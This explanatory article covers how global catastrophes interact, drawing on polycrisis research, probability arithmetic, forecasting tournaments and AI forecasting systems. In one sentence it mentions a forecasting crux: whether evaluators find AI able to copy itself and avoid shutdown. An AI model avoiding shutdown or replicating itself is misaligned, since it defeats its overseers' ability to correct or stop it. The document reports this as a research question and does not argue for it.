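# AI-assisted forecasting and analysis of interacting global catastrophic risks

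## How can one global catastrophe make another more likely?

Global catastrophic risks are risks of worldwide disaster, and one such disaster can set off or worsen another. Researchers usually discuss these risks one at a time, most often nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a large war closes the ports of a region that exports grain and fertiliser. Food prices rise elsewhere, and harvests shrink where farmers can no longer afford fertiliser. Hungry people resist infection less well, and many leave home to look for food. An outbreak that a working health service would have contained then spreads through the camps where they gather, and many of the total deaths occur there, far from the fighting.

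*Are we headed toward a "polycrisis"?* (Drezner, 2023) describes how troop movements and wartime censorship helped influenza spread during the First World War. The combined costs of the war and the pandemic then weakened the postwar order, and hyperinflation and illiberal ideologies followed.

It is difficult to estimate how likely such chains are, and analysts have begun to use AI for part of the work. They ask language models to put probabilities on future events, and build models of how a crisis in one area affects others. How useful these tools can be depends on how risks interact.

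Researchers disagree about how bad a disaster must be to count as catastrophic. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for an event that kills 10 to 25% of humanity or brings down civilisation. The usual minimum of 10% means roughly 800 million deaths today. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets a far lower threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Covid-19 meets the lower threshold but falls far short of the higher one. Existential risk is a narrower category, covering human extinction or a comparably grave and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed most people would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about compound disasters. Several manageable disturbances may coincide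 and wear down the capacity to respond, but showing that this leads to a permanent end "requires a further causal argument".

Two risks interact when one event changes the probability or severity of the other. Often the first event does this without changing the second hazard itself. Disaster researchers distinguish the hazard, which is the harmful event, from vulnerability, the weakness that turns the event into a disaster. Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research written for forecasters, uses the example of a shooting. The bullet is the hazard, and the victim's vulnerability is the body's dependence on circulating blood and working organs. Cooke adds exposure (standing in the bullet's path), capacity (the ability to limit damage and heal) and response (first aid, which can also make things worse). In an earthquake, badly constructed houses are part of the vulnerability,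 and neighbours with tools and experience are part of the capacity. A famine leaves people weaker when a virus arrives and uses up money and staff that would have gone into fighting the outbreak.

This makes it hard to attribute a catastrophe to a single risk. Cooke imagines climate change, inequality and AI-driven misinformation pushing a group of terrorists to release engineered pathogens, which wipe out humanity largely because dysfunctional governments respond too late. Classifying this scenario as a synthetic biology risk would leave out most of its causes. Cooke argues that forecasters tend to treat hazards separately, as matters of chance, and give little thought to why societies are vulnerable. The criticism seems fair, although Cooke's list of factors shows where somemight intervene without providing a probability.

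### Feedback and synchronous failure

Whether a disruption grows or dies away depends on feedback, which occurs when the effects of a change in a system act back on that change. Stabilising feedback works against the change. When oil gets more expensive, for example, producers sell more and drivers use less, so the price falls back. Destabilising feedback adds to the change. In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) argue that this happened in the oil market in the first half of 2008, when rising prices drew in speculators who pushed prices higher still. Systems researchers call stabilising feedback "negative" and destabilising feedback "positive", which regularly confuses people because the positive kind is often the harmful one. Drezner, for instance, uses "negative feedback" to mean the harmful kind.

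Homer-Dixon and colleagues wanted to explain why several crises might happen together for reasons other than chance. They start from three long-term trends. The human economy has grown very large relative to the natural systems it draws on. Connections between societies have become denser and faster. Institutions, technologies and crops have become more alike, so whatever causes one to fail may cause many to fail. They then describe three processes, which they expect to act in combination.

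In a "long fuse big bang", a stress builds up slowly until it exceeds what a system can cope with, and the system then changes abruptly. Overload begins when stress divided by coping capacity passes one. Nobody can measure either quantity well, so the ratio is more an illustration than a calculation, though a useful one. Overload can result from rising stress or falling capacity, so a catastrophe that exhausts a country's reserves can push it into another crisis even when the other stresses on it have not changed.

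In "simultaneous stresses", two or more pressures act on the same system, and the effect of removing one depends on how they combine. An outbreak of a mosquito-borne disease needs both the pathogen and the mosquito, so removing either prevents it. But if each stress could overload the system by itself, removing one leaves the danger in place. Real cases can mix the two patterns.

The remaining process is the "ramifying cascade", in which a sudden shock at one point of a tightly connected network spreads to distant points. Drezner's account of September 2008 shows that the connections can be hard to see. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the oldest money market fund, which had invested some of its assets in Lehman, had to price its shares below a dollar, and credit markets everywhere froze. Few observers had expected trouble in money market funds, which investors regarded as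 nearly free of risk.

The food crisis of the same year involved all three processes. According to Homer-Dixon and colleagues, good new farmland was running short and each additional unit of fertiliser, machinery or irrigation was yielding less. Bad weather, rich countries' promotion of biofuels and expensive oil then hit a food system with little spare capacity. The average world price of food nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. Several countries responded by banning exports, which made the spike worse for everyone who depended on imports.

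They apply the same scheme to the financial crash, with less certainty. Oil rose from $90 a barrel to nearly $150 in six months. In June 2008 American petrol passed $4 a gallon, and they suggest that this pushed owners of distant suburban houses into default, which undermined the securities that banks had built on those mortgages. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about what set off the crash. Both cases are also illustrations chosen by the framework's inventors. The cases show that crises can combine in this way, but not that future crises will do so more often, which is the larger claim.

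Homer-Dixon and colleagues observe that after most past disasters, other societies remained largely unharmed and could send food, money and knowledge. A crisis that spreads through global connections to nearly every society leaves few able to help. They acknowledge that the networks that spread a failure also carry the supplies for repairing it. More connection therefore helps with local disasters, though it may hurt in global ones.

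### Stresses, triggers and crises

Nine years later, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues simplified these ideas into the stress-trigger-crisis model. A stress is a slow process, such as rising inequality or a warming climate, that makes a system less stable over years or decades. A trigger is a fast event, such as a bankruptcy or an uprising. A crisis occurs when the two together push the system out of its normal range and harm large numbers of people. The system is usually pictured as a ball in a bowl. Stresses make the bowl shallower, so a knock that would once have only rolled the ball around inside now sends it over the edge. The crisis lasts until the system settles, either back into its old state or into a new one, which may be stable but still miserable for the people living in it.

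Under this definition, Lawrence and colleagues class the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as an acute risk of a crisis rather than a crisis, because nuclear war did not occur. In the model, stresses change slowly and are somewhat predictable, whereas triggers are mostly local and random. An analyst may therefore be able to tell that a system is close to a crisis long before anyone can predict what will trigger it, or when.

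The model becomes more useful when it covers several systems. Lawrence and colleagues treat food, energy, health, finance and security, among others, as separate global systems and ask how a stress, trigger or crisis in one can reach another. They list six routes. Two systems may share a stress, as when an ageing population both burdens hospitals and shrinks the workforce. They may share a trigger, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed set off crises in both energy and food. Stresses in different systems can also reinforce each other. Food insecurity keeps poor families from spending on education or enterprise, and the resulting poverty makes their food supply less secure.

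Stress in one system can produce the trigger for a crisis in another. For example, a warming climate disrupts habitats and brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, which raises the chance that a new virus crosses over to humans. A full crisis can add to the stresses or supply the triggers elsewhere. Covid-19 deepened inequality, and government spending in response to it helped set off inflation. Two crises already under way can also change each other's course. A security crisis takes money and attention away from climate policy, and climate disruption sharpens conflicts over resources and drives migration.

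These routes can combine into a feedback loop. For example, a pandemic overwhelms hospitals, and the failing hospitals make the pandemic worse. Lawrence and colleagues sketch a larger loop in which economic turmoil brings nationalist authoritarians to power. These leaders withdraw from international cooperation, which deepens the turmoil and slows action on climate change. Extreme weather then drives migration, which strengthens the nationalists. The researchers say that none of this is inevitable. The evidence for these links also varies greatly. Pandemics are known to overload hospitals, while the path from extreme weather through mass migration to war is much more speculative, but a diagram shows both with the same kind of arrow. Turning such diagrams into computable models takes further work, such as the Polycrisis Core Model.

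These diagrams depict a "polycrisis". The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word in the 1990s, the historian Adam Tooze popularised it in 2022, and the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2023 made it fashionable. Lawrence and colleagues define a global polycrisis as the causal entanglement of crises in several global systems in ways that significantly degrade humanity's prospects. Together, the crises do different and usually greater harm than they would have done separately. Simultaneous crises count as a polycrisis only if they affect one another. A polycrisis does not have to kill a tenth of humanity, and Lawrence and colleagues believe the world is already in one.

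### Do crises really make each other worse?

Many people dislike the word "polycrisis", including the historian Niall Ferguson, who told the Davos audience that it described "just history happening". On the blog Noahpinion in November 2022, the economist Noah Smith argued that news reports favour disasters and that people readily see connections that are weak or absent. He disputed some of the arrows in Tooze's diagram of links between the world's crises. One led from China to the boycott of Russian gas, which China had not joined. Another ran from oil prices to the climate crisis, although expensive oil helps to reduce emissions. If crises are only loosely linked, then while one gets worse another is probably getting better, as in a diversified investment portfolio.

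Smith also pointed to buffers, or stabilising feedbacks, such as markets adjusting, voters punishing extremists, and central banks raising interest rates to curb inflation. Such responses often help with problems they weren't designed to solve, which Smith calls a "polysolution". The New Deal was a response to the Depression, but it also gave the United States a system of social insurance. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Commission proposed raising the European Union's 2030 renewable energy target from 40 to 45% for security reasons, a change that would also benefit the climate.

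Drezner adds two cases in which one crisis relieved another. China's prolonged Covid lockdowns severely slowed its economy, and the resulting weak demand helped keep world inflation down. A mild autumn and winter, probably connected with climate change, spared Europe much of the harm that Russia had hoped to do by cutting off its gas. Drezner also questions the reasoning of those who warn of a polycrisis. They insist that global systems are too complex for anyone to predict cause and effect in them, so he asks how they can know that a crisis in one system will make the others worse rather than better.

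Among the proponents, Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood answer Ferguson in *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion* that the past is no longer a good guide. Greenhouse gases now trap additional heat at a rate they put at 600,000 Hiroshima-sized bombs a day, and the warming makes outbreaks of animal-borne disease more likely. This establishes that one stress is new and very large, but it leaves Drezner's question mostly unanswered, since a new stress could still produce crises that partly offset each other. *Global polycrisis* concedes that one crisis may occasionally dampen another, but holds that the real danger lies in the loops where each keeps worsening the other.

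In their 2015 paper, Homer-Dixon and colleagues had already responded to the claim that crises bring out the best in people. They agreed that a crisis creates openings for reform, but argued that societies often fail to use them or use them badly. They also noted that many of the gravest problems, such as a damaged climate, involve goods that nobody owns, so the markets that drive much innovation offer little incentive to solve them.

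The scale of the shock may matter more than any of this. Nearly every buffer on Smith's list depends on a working market, central bank or electorate, and those institutions survived the shocks that Smith and Drezner describe. A war or pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people could destroy them, and the buffers would then fail too. This is a reason to expect the most extreme catastrophes to mainly worsen other risks, even if smaller shocks often ease them. But it is an inference, and there are few historical cases to test it against.

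The same event can raise some risks and lower others. *The Polycrisis*, a newsletter from Phenomenal World, describes the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran in 2026 as "the mother of all commodity-supply shocks", but also reports that the war is speeding up the move away from fossil fuels. The sceptics are right that the existence of a link between two risks doesn't establish its direction, so analysts have to estimate the direction for each pair.

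### What interaction does to the numbers

A small calculation shows how much depends on that estimate. If two disasters are independent and each has a 5% chance of happening in a century, the chance that both happen is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or 9.75%.

Now suppose that A makes B more likely. If A happens, the chance of B rises to 30%, and if A does not happen, it stays at 5%. The chance of both is now 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%, six times what it was when the two were independent. The chance of at least one is still 9.75%, because getting through the century with neither still requires avoiding A (95%) and then avoiding B given that A has not happened (also 95%). B's overall chance rises only from 5% to 6.25%. Multiplying the overall chances of A and B (5% and 6.25%) would put the chance of both at 0.31%, about a fifth of the true value.

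| Relation between A and B | Overall chance of B | Both happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| A raises B to 30% | 6.25% | 1.5% | 9.75% |
| A lowers B to 1% | 4.8% | 0.05% | 9.75% |
| Neither affects the other, but they share a cause | 5% | 1.25% | 8.75% |

The row where A lowers B shows the sceptics' case, in which the first crisis prompts reforms that protect against the second. The probability of both disasters is then one-fifth of what it would be if they were independent, and their separate probabilities again barely change.

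Suppose a shared stress has a 20% chance of arising in the century. If it arises, A and B each have a 25% chance; otherwise neither can happen. The two disasters then coincide five times as often as they would if they were independent, even though neither affects the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* emphasizes the difference between a failure that spreads and failures with a common source, such as many institutions relying on the same AI model. Preventing A also makes B less likely if A causes B, but not if both come from a shared stress, in which case the effort should go into the stress.

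The size of the effect also depends on what "risk" means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against treating the probability of a particular catastrophe as interchangeable with expected loss, the average harm weighted by probability. Suppose each disaster alone does one unit of harm and the two together do two. If A raises the probability of B to 30%, the expected loss increases by only an eighth, from 0.10 to 0.1125. But if the second disaster strikes people whom the first has left without food or hospitals, the pair might do five units of harm. The expected loss then rises from 0.1075 to 0.1575, an increase of nearly half. Accounting for the interaction therefore changes the expected loss much more if, as the polycrisis researchers claim, entangled crises do more harm than separate ones.

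Published rankings of global risks mostly leave out how one risk affects another. In *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis*, Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon (2024) object that such lists order risks by likelihood times harm and treat each as independent of the rest. The World Economic Forum's annual report does link risks, but it bases the links on surveys. These links show which risks respondents associate, but not which risks cause others or whether one risk might reduce another. Lawrence and colleagues also suspect that the survey answers reflect recent news, since only four of the top ten risks in the Forum's 2023 report were still in the top ten a year later.

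### Probability forecasts and their scores

For events with few or no precedents, figures such as 5% and 30% come largely from judgement. A probability forecast is a numerical judgement about a question with a definite answer, such as a 20% chance that two named countries will be at war before a given date. A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong, because events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen, but one can measure a forecaster's accuracy over many questions.

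The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A forecaster who said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. Averaged over many questions, the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

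Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gave 20% to each of fifty events, about ten of them should have occurred; if twenty-five did, the forecasts were much too low. But in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score captures this shortcoming, since that forecaster averages 0.21 and one who correctly foresaw each wet and dry day would score zero.

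Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. An AI forecaster is a language model set up to do the same job. Its builders give it a search tool to find recent news, instructions on how to reason about the question, and a way to combine several answers into one, such as taking the median. Because it works quickly, an analyst can ask it far more questions than they could ask a panel of people, including the many "if A, then how likely is B?" questions needed to analyze interacting risks.

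Those conditional questions are harder to score than ordinary ones. To describe the pair of disasters above, a forecaster must estimate the chance of A, the chance of B if A happens, and the chance of B if A does not. Only one of the last two figures can be checked, since A either happens or it doesn't. When A is a rare catastrophe, the unchecked figure will almost always be the chance of B if A happens, which is the figure that made the double disaster six times as likely.

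## How reliable are human estimates of catastrophic risk?

The largest organised attempt to put probabilities on global catastrophes was the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and summarised the results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects related to existential risk. According to the blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill so that the two groups would agree on good predictions.

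### The tournament and its estimates

The tournament had four stages, during which participants revised their own forecasts while debating with teammates. Each team also summarised its members' main arguments. Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive reasons. Some questions ran to 2100, too late to base prizes on outcomes, so the organisers also asked participants to predict the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts. For dates after 2030, they rewarded the participants whose predictions were closest to those forecasts.

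*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a design paper published before the tournament, proposed a safeguard for the reward for persuasion, in which an argument is measured by how much it improves its readers' Brier scores. Suppose an argument moves a reader's forecast from 30% to 50%. If the event happens, the reader's score improves from 0.49 to 0.25, and the writer earns credit for the difference. If it doesn't happen, the score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25, and the writer loses credit. This calculation requires a known outcome, so it can't yet be applied to forecasts of extinction by 2100.

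The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. These are the superforecasters' median probabilities for 2100, as Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports them:

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
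| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Natural causes other than pathogens | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

The domain experts were more worried, with medians of 20% for a catastrophe from any cause and 6% for extinction. AI experts gave 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction by AI, and the extinction figure was about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups' estimates were closest on nuclear war, although the nuclear experts' 0.55% for extinction was seven times the superforecasters' estimate. Other published estimates are even further apart. Hadshar lists estimates for AI over roughly the next century that include 0.0005% and the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, though Ord's covers any existential catastrophe.

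A lower probability did not always mean a lower priority. When the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest this is easier to explain if people looked for support for what they already believed than if they patiently weighed evidence. They also suggest that people looked for such support more freely when no outcome would soon embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

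Poor communication and the selection of experts may also be part of the explanation. In comments on the Institute's announcement, former participants complained that notes were hastily written and that replies took a week or more. One commenter cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual. Another quoted the finding that 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated preventing extinction as a priority. The experts' median estimates may therefore not represent the views of their professions.

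Estimates can also depend heavily on how a question asks for a probability. When the Institute surveyed members of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of a percentage lowered their estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the Institute thought the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or firmer views, would be less susceptible. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller could still explain most of the gap between the groups.

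### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them, and the largest surprises concerned AI. Participants had submitted their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Three of the AI questions asked how well language models would do on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Institute's post *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what then happened:

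| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by much more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their greater accuracy on AI may have come partly from a general expectation of change.

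Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

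The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so neither the worried nor the unworried can yet cite their record as support. The Institute had hoped that short-run results would show whose long-run views to trust, but 38 questions over less than three years are a weak test. The next large batch resolves in 2030.

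A survey after the tournament gives some support to the idea that superforecasters who underestimated AI progress also underestimated AI risk. The 78 superforecasters who answered had given AI a median 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Their median for extinction by 2100 rose to 1% when they were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. However, as Hadshar quotes it, the second question was about human extinction without specifying AI as the cause, and 1% was already the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause. Part of the increase may therefore come from the wording. The experts' figure was still six times as high when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive, so the speed of progress accounts for only part of the disagreement.

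### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute studied the disagreement through an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they differ. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism had suggested the concerned experts. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments.

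Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement. They also largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They differed over what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought that killing every human would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and they were more confident that society would respond to the danger. The groups gave similar probabilities (30% and 40%) to AI causing at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or very low wellbeing.

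Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

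The disagreement rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, such as humans, less intelligent ones have often gone extinct. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the Institute's post argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against its argument. The objection has some force, but those records come mainly from short-run questions about politics and economics. On the tournament's AI questions, superforecasters did worse than the experts they disagreed with.

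### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Forecasts for 2100 may be impossible to score now, but predictions of other people's forecasts are easy to check. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) therefore divide forecasters with good records into separate teams and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median. If the teams cannot communicate, and each expects the other to be trying to get the right answer, a forecaster's best guess of the other team's median should match their best guess of the truth.

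They illustrate the problem with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if all three agree. All three could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if they know that one of them always does the modelling, and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same figure, 500 million is the only stable answer.

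In one experiment, researchers recruited 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities, including oil prices and Covid cases, about four weeks ahead. They promised one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, the accuracy group and the matching group did almost equally well, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

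The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this setup differs from reciprocal scoring, in which the teams predict each other's forecasts. Participants in the experiment were predicting the forecasts of a panel that could win prizes for accuracy and whose forecasts would soon be checked against real events. When two teams predict each other's forecasts on a question about 2100, neither team's forecasts will soon be checked in this way.

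Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using knowledge that others lack. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help when most people would overlook an article, but not when everyone shares a mistaken assumption. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. For example, if most forecasters treat hazards as separate, the method will reward those who do the same.

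Tournament participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts thought extinction much less likely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the corresponding figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors probably understood their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates.

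Hadshar attributes the superforecasters' advantage to their predictions of other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. The superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting experts. A simpler cause may be that people often assume others think as they do. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' forecasts of it. When most estimates are low, this assumption gives worried people bad scores whether or not their worry is justified. The top fifth of AI experts also consisted of only five people. Reciprocal scores are therefore a weak reason to prefer the lower estimates.

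### Asking about two risks together

The tournament's headline estimates covered each risk separately and then the total, so they show little about how the risks interact. The superforecasters' medians for the separate catastrophic risks add up to 7.98%, while their median for the total was 9.05%. For extinction, the sum is 0.47% and the total 1%. The forecasters may have left room for unlisted causes, or for combinations in which no single cause would kill enough people by itself. But medians from different questions need not add up, and the organisers asked about pathogens in a separate survey because their funders feared that open discussion might spread dangerous information. Interactions can also leave the total unchanged, so even a consistent total would not show whether the forecasters expected any.

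Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war. This correlation concerns people's outlooks and does not show that they expected an AI disaster to cause a nuclear one.

The organisers had compound disasters in mind. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock open their design paper with a nuclear and biological war between great powers in the 2030s, which automated weapons make worse and which kills at least 600 million people. A toll of 600 million would fall short of the tournament's 10% threshold.

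To capture interactions, an organiser has to ask conditional questions. A pair about nuclear war and pandemics might look like this:

- If a nuclear war in 2030 kills 100 million people, what is the probability that a pandemic kills at least 1% of humanity by the end of 2035?
- If no nuclear war occurs before the end of 2035, what is the probability of such a pandemic by then?

The difference between the answers may not be the effect of the war. Karger, Monrad and colleagues illustrate the problem using mask mandates. A forecaster may believe that mandates save lives and still predict more deaths if one passes, because governments are more likely to impose them when an epidemic is severe. Similarly, a world that has a nuclear war may already have had hostile governments with biological weapons programmes. For policies, the researchers propose asking what would happen if a government adopted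 the measure immediately, with everything else unchanged. The first question above could likewise specify that the war began with an accidental launch. Such wording makes the answer more useful for understanding causes, but nobody can check it against an ordinary record of outcomes.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) presents a way to find good conditional questions. The researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to name events that would change their estimate of the risk of extinction by AI before 2100, and to say by how much. Each event became a branch in a "conditional tree". The researchers wrote 75 precise questions based on the interviews, and eight superforecasters answered them. The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which is how much learning the answer would be expected to change someone's estimate. Among questions due to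 resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. But eight people is a very small sample, and some of the forecasts were made in under a minute.

One of the five highest-ranked questions in that comparison, whether pathogens capable of causing extinction would become feasible by 2030, connected two risks. The superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction by AI both if this happened and if it did not. However, the 2030 event is a new capability rather than a catastrophe. The method tends to leave out links between catastrophes because interviewers looked for events that participants considered at least 10% likely, sometimes assuming an earlier event in the tree had occurred. The superforecasters in the tournament gave a nuclear catastrophe only a 4% chance by 2100. Value of information also falls as an event becomes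 less likely, so a question about how a nuclear war would change the risk of a pandemic would tend to rank low even if the effect were large.

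## How accurate are AI forecasters today?

The best AI forecasters now score about as well as very good human forecasters on questions about the next few weeks or months. In mid-2025 they were clearly worse. The tests behind this conclusion cover elections, company results, economic statistics and similar topics, with very few questions about global catastrophes.

### From a question to a probability

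In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) tried an AI forecaster made by FutureSearch. Some philanthropists had recently started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, so Alexander asked how likely it was that the American rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system split the research among three subagents (separate runs of a model). Within two minutes they had read 16 websites, and the system was looking into whether many homes could adopt a certain kind of air cleaning. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. The forecast cost $8.

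The system explained that several things would all have to go right. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine research have failed. Under the project's own plan, products were at least five to seven years away, and few people would regularly use a nasal spray against a mild illness. The system also gave a lower estimate because the United States keeps no routine count of colds, so a halving might be impossible to demonstrate. A philanthropist deciding whether to fund the work would want this last reason left out of the estimate, because it concerns only whether anyone could show that colds had halved.

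A second system, from the company Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one reads the ambiguous wording. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody can score these forecasts until 2040, and all three may draw on the same pessimistic publications about cold vaccines.

Finding out what each step contributes requires taking a system apart and testing it on questions with known answers. Alur, Stadie and colleagues at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm, did this in *AIA Forecaster* (2025). Their system used o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and they tested it on 498 questions that superforecasters had also answered.

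The system runs ten separate times on each question. In each run, the model writes its own search queries and can base the next query on what it has read. Searching this way gave a Brier score of 0.1140, compared with 0.1174 when the model had to write three queries at the start and 0.1230 without search. Search helps far more when the news is recent. On 64 questions from live prediction markets, where people bet on future events, the system scored 0.1002 with search. Without search it scored 0.3609, which is worse than always answering 50%.

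A single run of an AI forecaster is erratic. It may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate (how often such events usually happen). Suppose half the runs give 0% and half give 100%. A run picked at random has an expected Brier score of 0.5 whatever the outcome, while the 50% average scores 0.25 (lower is better). Real runs disagree less, so the gain from averaging is smaller. Most of the gain comes from the first five runs.

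When Alur and colleagues asked a language model to read the forecasts from all ten runs and give a final probability, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the plain average. They had more success with a "supervisor" that finds points on which the runs disagree, such as the right base rate, and searches for evidence about them. The system uses the supervisor's new probability only if the supervisor's confidence in the change is high, and otherwise keeps the average.

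The last step corrects for language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%, which the researchers think probably comes from training on human ratings. The correction, called Platt scaling, raises the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), to the power of √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, and 85% becomes 95%. The correction makes a forecast worse when the original is on the wrong side of 50%. If the model gives 30% to an event that then happens, the correction will have lowered the forecast to 19%. It also shrinks small probabilities drastically, turning 5% into 0.6%. An analyst estimating the probability of a catastrophe would need to know whether a system applies such a step, since the researchers tested it on much more ordinary questions.

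| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Search, one run | 0.1182 |
| Search, average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Average of ten runs, with supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten runs, with correction | 0.1076 |
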